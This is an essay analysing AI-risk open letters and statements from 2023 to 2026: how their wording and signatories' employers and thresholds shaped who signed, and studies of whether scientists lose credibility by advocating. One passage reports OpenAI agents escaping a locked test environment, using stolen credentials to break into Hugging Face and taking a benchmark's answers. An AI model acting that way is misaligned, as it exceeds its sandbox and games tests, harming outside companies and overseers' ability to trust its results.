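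People also sign texts they partly disagree with, and few refuse over a single clause they would have written differently. Answering questions about the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent" and said this was fine. Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* published their reservations next to their names.

The model's more serious flaw is its assumption that every clause is equally popular. If people sign only when they accept the whole text, it can't get more signatures than its least popular clause allows. Suppose 95% of the 1,000 sympathisers accept each of four clauses in a letter, but only 10% accept the fifth, which calls for a halt. At most 100 will sign. Removing the call for a halt would gain the organiser hundreds of signatures, while removing the other four clauses would gain almost none.

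Who signs a statement seems to depend more on its content than on its length. FLI's 2025 demand has 30 words, eight more than the CAIS statement, and the chief executives turned it down. *Pacing the Frontier* runs to more than 150 words, with claims about automated research, competition between countries and the lack of suitable tools, and Amodei signed it along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Hendrycks was probably right to avoid a long list of proposals, but leaving out the one that Altman had publicly objected to may have mattered more.

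An extra clause can even repel the people it was meant to attract. Ball said he would have kept quiet about the 2025 statement if FLI had just written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was bothered by the promise to lift the ban once there was agreement that the work was safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he assumed FLI had added those conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

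### The dispute over vagueness

Ball also complained, as Mowshowitz reported at the time, that FLI's 2025 statement didn't define how a prohibition would work. He thought that any version specific enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". Without global coordination, he argued, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, so a prohibition would need an international body strong enough to stop everyone. Ball feared that body more than he feared the technology. In his view, FLI was asking people to approve the appealing part of a policy while leaving out how it would be enforced.

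The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that they create common knowledge: everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. People who privately oppose a race to superintelligence can then discover how many others do too, and work out a plan together. Alexander also questioned whether enforcement had to look the way Ball imagined, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

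Tegmark replied by comparing the issue to child labour. He argued that reformers were right to call for a ban before anyone had settled what counted as a child or as labour, and that legislators dealt with the definitions later. Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

Ball is right about the analogy, at least in part. An inspector can see children working in a factory, but a regulator enforcing FLI's prohibition would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had finished building it, and experts don't agree on the warning signs. However, a permanent ban, which Ball said he would have let pass, would leave superintelligence just as undefined and need just as much enforcement, which weakens his position. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about how he would have reacted to such a ban,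 and that seems likely.

The argument resumed in July 2026, with people taking different sides this time, because *Pacing the Frontier* is also vague. It doesn't specify what the tools are, who would control them or when anyone should use them. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. Ball, who had criticized undefined bans, also signed.

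His two positions may be consistent. In 2025 he objected that FLI had no account of how a halt would work, and in 2026 he signed a request to develop one. He wrote that having no plan for slowing down would be negligent. Vague wording is also less risky in a request for research than in a prohibition. Governments can choose not to use tools that turn out badly, but a badly drafted ban applies to everyone from the day it becomes law.

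In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought the 2026 letter's wording was close to perfect for its purpose. He praised it for separating preparation from action, and for using "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown". He also approved of not spelling out the threat of extinction. He placed the letter on the "Pareto frontier" between what a letter can say and who will sign it, meaning that stronger wording would have lost signatories and only weaker wording could have gained them.

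Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter in 2023 because he thought it was deeply flawed, but at first he was glad it existed. He later called that reaction a mistake, because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. If he is right, a badly worded statement can hurt even people who refuse to sign it.

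Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the 2026 text was far too gentle and went through it clause by clause. It opens with the claim that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares read this as a polite way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, the authorities would close it at once.

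Soares's most interesting objection was to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected ordinary readers would take it to mean problems companies already have, such as models that break out of their test environments, while the signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. He wanted the statement to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the statement existed, and called it decent by the standards of 2024.

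Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, said the authors had made it so on purpose, and preferred Soares's sentence to theirs. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost them many signatories. They also disagreed about a clause on work "already underway" to monitor new models. Soares saw it as an attempt by the companies to pretend they had things under control, while Mowshowitz saw it as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely to extend a policy it already has.

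Signatories' own comments support Soares on the facts. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints remarks in which Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed the text as written, then put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. A member of Congress who read only the statement would not guess that. Other signatories were worried about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban.

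Sawyer would not have signed any text that revealed Thomas's estimate, so the authors had to choose between including the estimate and keeping Sawyer. They partly addressed the problem by letting people publish comments, and 70 of the launch-day signatories did so. This let alarmed signatories give their own views without committing anyone else to them. But few officials will read 70 comments, and Soares is probably right that most will come away with a milder impression than many signatories intended. Mowshowitz answers that people can argue later about how much needs to be done, which is reasonable if there is time for that, but Soares doubts there is.

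### What else had changed by July 2026

Amodei declined to sign the first statement and Ball attacked it, but both men signed the second only nine months later. The change from prohibition to preparation is an obvious explanation, but other events in those months could also have influenced them.

On 21 July, a week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Altman said it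 was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) names the incident as "almost certainly" the main catalyst for the statement. The timing and the mood at the companies fit that explanation, but only one of the 70 launch-day comments in *Pacing the Frontier* mentions the break-in, and it came from Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta. Most of the others are about the speed of progress or the race between companies. OpenAI's employees had good reason not to bring up their own company's embarrassment, so their silence is weak evidence. But the Anthropic and Google employees who commented didn't mention the break-in either, and they had no such reason to avoid it.

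Calls for a way to slow down also predated the incident. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and when it endorsed the July statement it cited its own June research on AI systems that improve themselves. In his comment, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked to his March essay on restraining AI development. Mowshowitz said that he had already supported preparation before the break-in. For him, the news strengthened the case for slowing down immediately, which the statement didn't call for. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people had "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. The incident probably brought in signatures and attention, but it doesn't explain why the statement called for tools to pace automated research and not, say, for better security at OpenAI.

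Faster AI progress is a stronger alternative to the wording as an explanation for who signed. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. People close to this work noticed the effect on their own jobs. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote in his comment that the models did more of the work every month and had significantly sped up his team. His colleague Alex Cloud had stopped writing code. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, called the recent pace "a shock".

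Such people might have signed a stronger text in July 2026 than they would have in 2025, but the wording still seems to have mattered. FLI never closed its superintelligence statement, so anyone the new models had persuaded could have signed it. Amodei, Pachocki and the others could choose that month between FLI's call for a prohibition and a request for preparation, and they chose the request. FLI's reputation or the company of their colleagues may also have influenced them, but faster progress can't explain the choice, because progress was the same whichever text they signed.

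Within weeks, progress in AI did change what the chief executives would say. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace development, which goes beyond asking for the tools to do it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed him publicly within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", while Hassabis said that the details needed work but the direction was right. The four men accepted a stronger demand than the employees had made in July, though it still used the verb "pace". Amodei also argued that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, a limit that FLI had not set.

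Some people on the 2026 list could sign only because they had changed employers. Ball announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI on 6 July. He had been eligible for about three weeks when the statement came out, and could not have signed it in June, even with the same opinions. Anca Dragan had moved from Berkeley to Google, and Dawn Song to Meta. Their new jobs made them eligible but probably didn't change their views on AI risk, since both had signed the CAIS statement as professors.

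Ball is harder to judge. He went from independent critic to employee of a company that endorsed the statement, and the move may have affected his views or what he was willing to say. He also seems to have become more worried. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he wrote in September that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Yet his reason for signing matches his complaint from the year before, and the pacing he had in mind was modest. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew were thinking of a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

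## Why researchers sign, decline or stay silent

Hardly any early signatories of the pause letter expected it to lead to a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report this in *Why They're Worried*, based on interviews and questionnaires they carried out for an MIT course within two months of the letter's publication.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and then nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because email from another MIT address was sure to arrive. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 of the contributors, and the rest filled in one of two online forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

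No interviewee was confident that a pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Some people signed even though they disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said he had weighed it up and signed because on average it matched what he believed.

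They mostly wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development, which they all considered too fast. Some were addressing developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was addressing governments, and said that regulators would make a difference where a thousand signatures wouldn't. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed.

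Only a few of these signatories shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Many of the others worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a handful of companies, so it would be a mistake to count their signatures as votes for a pause to prevent extinction. James Koppel, one of the few who did share that focus, argued that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

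Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They approached signatories, which leaves out people who thought the alarm unjustified and people who shared it but disliked the remedy. Nobody had reviewed their paper. The timing may also have affected the answers, because most interviews took place in late April and early May, when the companies were visibly still racing and it was easy to say that one had never expected them to stop.

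### Reasons for refusing a text one agrees with

People who share a statement's view but decline to sign it are harder to find, because no public list names them. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who writes as Ishual, met some of them in 2025. Their *Safety researchers should take a public stance* urged researchers who work at AI companies but would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to say so openly. The two also privately circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, mostly among safety researchers outside the frontier AI companies.

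Some of the people the statement's two organisers asked to sign agreed with its view but refused. The organisers later published the reasons people gave, with a reply to each. They gave no counts, so we can't tell how many people they asked, how many refused or which reason was most common. Some of those who refused may also have given the most polite reason they had.

Several complaints were about wording. People found a term ambiguous, preferred their own phrasing, or would have signed if the statement had mentioned the issue they cared about most. The organisers replied that almost everyone has a favourite version that few others share, that additions put off people with other priorities, and that any change means going back to everyone who has already agreed. Signatories could publish their caveats separately. The organisers accepted that people had a good reason not to sign if the statement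 misrepresented their views, but added that such people might have to write a bestseller and go on many podcasts to make their real views as widely known.

Others said they couldn't support a permanent ban, or wanted the text to explain how governments would lift it. The organisers answered that the text did not mention permanence and that any ban can be overturned. They had in mind a ban about as durable as those on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Dean Ball had objected to FLI's conditions for lifting its prohibition, so an organiser can lose signatures by including such conditions or by leaving them out.

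Another group felt that taking a stance on policy requires more deliberation than giving an opinion on facts, and some said they weren't really experts. The organisers thought both concerns were fair, but replied that policymakers ask for clear signals from experts before taking difficult decisions, and that staying silent is not neutral. To avoid overstating anyone's expertise, they suggested listing the positions each signatory had held.

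Their reply supports a judgement about risk better than it supports a ban. Someone who has spent years studying how AI systems behave knows more than a member of Congress about whether engineers can control those systems, but probably not about whether countries would comply with a treaty. The organisers partly conceded this when they wrote that experts' authority covers only a small part of what a statement might contain. A researcher who accepts that limit could consistently sign the CAIS statement and decline to sign the organisers' statement.

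Some people didn't want to put themselves forward. The organisers called this a fair preference and suggested a conditional commitment, in which a person promises to sign once a set number of peers, or certain named people, have signed.

The last common worry was that the safety community has limited influence with officials and should perhaps save it, for instance until a catastrophe makes them willing to act. The organisers did not believe that signing would use up any influence. They argued that well-funded opponents speak up while the community stays silent, and that governments respond well to a crisis only if somebody has done the preparation beforehand. Ishual still found the CAIS statement useful in conversations two years after its publication.

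They are probably right about preparation, but too confident that signing has no downside, given the years of mockery that followed the pause letter. The CAIS statement doesn't seem to have drawn the same mockery, so the downside may depend on what people sign.

One commenter thought the organisers should have first asked the researchers they most wanted what they would be willing to sign, then written a text to fit, expecting several rounds of compromise. The commenter believed that CAIS had drafted its statement this way, and compared the method to that of scientific bodies, which revise their statements until no signatory has a major objection. Another participant thought FLI had secured some of its main signatories before showing the superintelligence statement more widely.

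This method should deal with most complaints about wording, including ones that no organiser would foresee. It would do little for people who fear exposure or think policy is not their business. It also favours mild texts, which can leave readers unsure what the signatories want. A policymaker told Ishual that the CAIS statement didn't make clear whether experts wanted international cooperation, and Ishual noted that one could even read it as a request for more research funding.

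### Disagreement, employers and the scholar's role

People may leave a statement unsigned because they disagree with the text, because of their employer, or because they think scholars shouldn't press for policies. An organiser needs to know which reason applies. A different text might win over someone who disagrees, and anonymity or a new job might free an employee to sign, but none of these will persuade a scholar who objects to advocacy itself.

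Demis Hassabis has said he didn't sign the pause letter because a six-month moratorium would not have helped. He said the whole world, including China, would have had to stop, and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and after ten years a teenager with a home computer might have the power of today's data centres. As head of an AI laboratory, he also had commercial reasons not to sign, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

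Geoffrey Hinton did not sign in early 2023. When he resigned from Google, he said he had not wanted to criticise it or other companies publicly until he left. He had also avoided public criticism in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work with the US military. According to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), he shared their objection but raised it privately with Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. Few employees have that option. Yoshua Bengio said Hinton could have stayed at Google and spoken out, but that his own sense of loyalty was too strong.

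But Hinton also thought the pause letter was mistaken. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he told CNN he hadn't signed because the United States should not stop while other countries, such as China, continued. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic". He said both after resigning, when he no longer had to consider Google, so he probably wouldn't have signed the letter even if he had left earlier. Resigning probably did allow him to sign the CAIS statement at the end of May. Around the same time, he also said that companies shouldn't scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. That is close to FLI's position, so he seems to have doubted that a pause was possible more than that it was desirable.

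Most employees have more to lose than Hinton did. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns and that some feared retaliation. They asked AI companies not to withhold financial benefits already earned by staff who criticised them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

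Thirteen current and former employees signed, six of them anonymously. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while six of the eight former employees gave theirs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Thirteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect this pattern if fear of an employer was the main obstacle. Hinton, who had left Google a year earlier, endorsed the letter, as did Bengio and Russell.

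The employee who told Max Tegmark that he would sign the superintelligence statement if he did not fear for his career is a similar case, though Tegmark is the only source. The pressure can also be milder than a threat to someone's job. In a discussion of Ishual and Bagiński's appeal, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that employees who used interviews to call the AI race insane would stop getting permission to give them. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that a global moratorium lasting decades would be better than the status quo, and that expressing such views inside Anthropic brought little social penalty.

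The DeepMind researcher opposed a ban anyway, as politically unrealistic and likely to go badly, and asked readers to consider that a silent colleague might simply disagree before blaming the silence on corruption. The request is reasonable, but people often both disagree with a statement and are under pressure not to sign it, as Hinton was. People whose employer would dislike their signature also have a motive to find the arguments against signing convincing, so even they may not know whether disagreement or pressure decided it.

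Scholarly reluctance is the hardest motive to document because scholars who think policy lies outside their role just don't reply, whereas employees who sign anonymously show that they are afraid of something. The best evidence comes from the group who told the organisers that policy was a different realm from facts. The commenter who wanted researchers to help with the drafting also thought they were right to care whether a sentence was literally true and to leave its effect on the press to others. Some scholars may also fear losing their reputation for neutrality, and psychologists have run experiments on whether the public trusts scientists less when they take positions on policy.

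### How one person can stop a hundred signatures

People who fear exposure will wait to see how many others sign, so a group can stay silent even if everyone in it agrees with the statement. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this using a riot as his example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they join. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so a high threshold can come from weak support or strong fear.

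Suppose 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. That one name is enough for the researcher with threshold 1, two names are enough for the next, and the list grows until all 100 have signed.

If the researcher with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first researcher would still sign, but nobody else would join after seeing a single name. A newspaper would report that experts were unanimous in the first case and that one researcher stood alone in the second, although the two groups are almost identical. Granovetter argued that outcomes are therefore a poor guide to what individuals think.

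Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have signed by round t. Everyone whose threshold is at most r(t) will have signed by the next round, so r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The list stops growing when F(r) = r.

The outcome can be just as fragile when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The formula gives about four signatories if the standard deviation is 12, but all 100 if it is 13. Average willingness is the same in both groups, but the more varied group has a few more people with low thresholds, and their signatures are enough to bring in the rest.

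Researchers who are each waiting for other names to appear would keep waiting even if they all supported the statement and knew that the others did too. They need common knowledge of who is ready to sign, which an organiser can create in several ways.

Conditional commitments are the most direct solution. Two people in the stuck group now have a threshold of 2, and each is waiting for the other. If both privately promise to sign as soon as two others do, the organiser can publish their names together with that of the person who needs no company. The person with threshold 3 then signs, followed by the person with threshold 4, and so on until all hundred have signed, instead of only one.

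In 2025, Tegmark invited company employees who worried about repercussions to email him a promise to sign if N of their colleagues did, with N being 5, 10 or any number they liked. An employee who makes such a promise risks little if too few colleagues come forward, provided that the organiser keeps it secret, so the offer helps only those who trust the organiser.

Signing anonymously is less risky, so people need to see fewer other signatures before they do it. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 would sign anonymously after seeing a single name, the list can start growing again, but only if the others count anonymous signatures toward their own thresholds. Someone who wants to see named colleagues first will keep waiting, so anonymous signatures may lengthen a list without making it any safer to sign by name.

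A well-known early signatory can also fill the gap. If people feel as safe behind one famous name as behind two ordinary ones, a famous first signatory will lead both people with a threshold of 2 to sign at once. Fame can attract people for other reasons too. Baeza-Yates disagreed with the pause letter's request and its reasons, but signed partly because its main signatories gave it a chance of public impact.

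Real lists are probably less fragile than Granovetter's example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in a group. In the stuck group, if any of the 99 people who are waiting signs on impulse, the list has two names and the rest follow. An organiser can expect to find a few impulsive people among hundreds of contacts, but not among a dozen.

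The model also has limits for AI statements. Some people think the text is wrong and would never sign, however many colleagues did. The DeepMind researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, had publicly asked for everyone to stop. Less than a year later, more than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They might have been waiting for one another, but the text they signed was also much milder than a call to stop.

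### A test case: "We Will Not Be Divided"

An employees' letter applied this reasoning in February 2026. The US Department of War wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label it a "supply chain risk". Outside organisers then invited staff at Google and OpenAI to sign "We Will Not Be Divided", which called on the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses.

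The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, they made an almost textbook argument from common knowledge, writing that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" and that the letter was meant to create shared understanding.

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at almost a thousand.

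A chain of thresholds would produce growth like this, but so would ordinary news coverage, since people can't sign a letter they haven't heard of. The difference between the companies is more informative. Between the first two counts, the number of signers at Google more than doubled, while the number at OpenAI barely changed. If everyone had been reacting to the same total, one might expect both to grow at a similar rate. Employees may instead watch their own colleagues, as Tegmark assumed when he asked how many others "from my company" a person would need. This is only weak evidence, because Google also has far more people left to recruit.

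About half of the signatories in Engadget's count were anonymous, although the organisers had verified all of them as current employees. Less than a quarter were anonymous on *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed as companies. People seem to hide their names more often when they are making demands of their own bosses. Still, around 225 current employees signed the letter Engadget reported on by name, while only one had done so on "Right to Warn". They may have felt safer signing alongside many others, but "Right to Warn" also criticised the companies' treatment of their staff more directly.

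Statements from senior people make the test harder to interpret. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. By the time of Engadget's count, Sam Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines. Employees who heard that may have felt safe to sign without waiting for others to sign first, and the list would have grown in much the same way. Separating the two explanations would require knowing when each person signed and whose names they had seen by then.

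OpenAI's later deal with the Pentagon counts slightly against the idea that Altman's approval explains the signatures. OpenAI made the deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. The list of signatures roughly doubled between Engadget's count, which came before the deal, and 10 March, and anger at the deal may have brought in some of the new names. The deal also shows that the letter's theory was incomplete. Employees at both companies now knew where the others stood, but OpenAI's leaders made the decision, and they gave in anyway.

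More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, went further and filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that in April, organisers said hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed another letter, which asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. The February list may have encouraged them by showing how many colleagues were willing to object, but Google's negotiations with the Pentagon gave them a separate reason to sign.

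None of these letters came close to including everyone. The closest an AI company came to a complete cascade was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and 738 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. They were backing a chief executive who might soon be their boss again, so signing was probably the safer choice for most of them, and by the end the 32 who hadn't signed stood out.

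## Whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Scholars who won't sign political statements often argue that people listen to scientists because they think scientists are impartial, and that a scientist who presses for a policy seems less so. They conclude that scientists who do this will lose influence and may reduce their colleagues' influence too. Gregory, Bridle and Wilson (2024) raise this worry about their own field, conservation, in *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges*. They warn that once researchers move into political advocacy, others may doubt their objectivity and value their opinion less.

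Researchers have tested both premises, mostly on climate scientists. But the argument also leaves out the attention that advocacy can bring. Scientists who never mention policy may keep their reputations intact but have no effect on policy, so a small loss of credibility could be worth accepting in order to be heard.

### Where a signature falls between science and advocacy

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) uses four roles for scientists in policy that the political scientist Roger Pielke described in 2007. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others, while a science arbiter answers other people's factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and lets others choose.

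Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, prefers to place scientists' messages on a continuum. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) explain in *Controversy matters* that a message's position depends on how much it contains normative judgement (judgement about what ought to happen). In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) place a scientist who says that humans are warming the climate near the scientific end, and one who recommends a specific policy because of economic preferences near the other.

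The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement belongs somewhere in the middle. Its signatories make a normative judgement that reducing the risk of extinction "should" be a global priority, but they don't choose a policy, so they don't fit any of Pielke's roles well. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is much nearer the advocacy end. Its signatories are issue advocates because they want one policy and have to make large guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* come closer to honest brokers, since they asked the government to create an option and left open whether to use it.

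Donner's continuum accounts for the normative judgement someone makes but not for how they express it. It puts a protester whose placard demands a ban on superintelligence at the same point as someone who makes the same judgement by signing the 2025 statement, although a passer-by might react to them very differently. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, address this by separating advocacy, which uses conventional channels, from activism, which is direct public action such as a demonstration. A scientist's demand can be mild and the action confrontational, or the other way round.

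### Impartiality and trust

According to van Sebille and colleagues, a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective. But people did not find the scientist less honest or trustworthy, and they thought the scientist was acting more in society's interest. This gives some support to the premise that advocacy makes scientists seem less impartial, but counts against the premise that their influence depends on impartiality. People seem to trust scientists for several reasons, and advocacy can weaken one while strengthening another.

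Van Sebille and colleagues found a similar trade in the Netherlands. In January 2025 they showed 996 people a text by a fictional professor about the effect of garden tiles on city temperatures. Half read a neutral version. The rest read one in which he told everyone to get rid of their tiles and said the government should do more to encourage green gardens. The researchers expected no difference, but readers of the advocating version rated him slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more concerned about society. The gain was a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the reported p-value and the size of the groups. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

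The advocating professor's extra credibility is weak evidence that advocacy is good for a scientist's reputation, because few people have strong feelings about garden tiles. He also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, so readers may have liked him for practising what he preached. Despite his extra credibility, the text didn't make readers any more inclined to work on their own gardens.

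An audience's expectations also matter. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anna Rabinovich and colleagues led some people to believe that climate scientists mainly want to inform the public, and others that they mainly want to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust among people who expected information but raised it among those who expected persuasion. If this holds generally, scientists lose trust by surprising their audience, so trying to persuade people is less risky for an open advocate than for a scientist with a reputation for neutrality.

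### The policy a scientist urges

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on scientists' advocacy. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*, by a member of the team, dates the experiment to summer 2014. Participants read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts.

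Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the posts represented six levels of advocacy. Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options or urged people to act. According to Skeptical Science's *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, his credibility also held when he called for strict limits on carbon emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants.

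Limits on coal are a specific and restrictive policy, so people can't have objected simply to a scientist being specific. The obvious explanation is that nuclear power was unpopular, but some readers may also have been surprised to hear a climate scientist recommend it, or thought it outside his expertise. One post can't separate these possibilities. The experiment could also have missed small losses of credibility. If participants were spread evenly, about 200 people read each post, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

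Beall and colleagues, who included Kotcher, then varied the subject as well as the policy. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece in which Wilson, now an expert on the relevant subject, discussed the flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the danger. In another he also proposed an uncontroversial law to warn the public, such as one requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants. In the third he proposed a controversial law, which for the flu meant compulsory annual vaccination. Readers rated his credibility from 1 to 8. The table gives the difference in points from the version that only described the danger.

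| Subject | Uncontroversial law | Controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Only the loss for compulsory flu vaccination is firmly established (p < 0.001). The three gains of more than 0.25 are statistically significant at the 5% level, but with eight comparisons, one or two such results could be due to chance. The loss is about 0.27 standard deviations, so Wilson kept most of his credibility even after proposing compulsory annual flu vaccination for everyone. A programming mistake gave the rating scale eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7. It affected every version equally, so it probably didn't cause the differences between them.

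Together, the two experiments suggest that advocacy in itself does little harm to scientists' credibility, but that supporting particular proposals does more. That would make a prohibition on superintelligence riskier to sign than a statement about priorities, but only if many people dislike the prohibition.

### Taking sides in an election

Scientists can lose far more trust by backing a politician. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement. The others read about the journal's new visual design.

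*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose by 0.11 and 0.05 on the same measures, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. The endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on either group's opinion of Biden or Trump.

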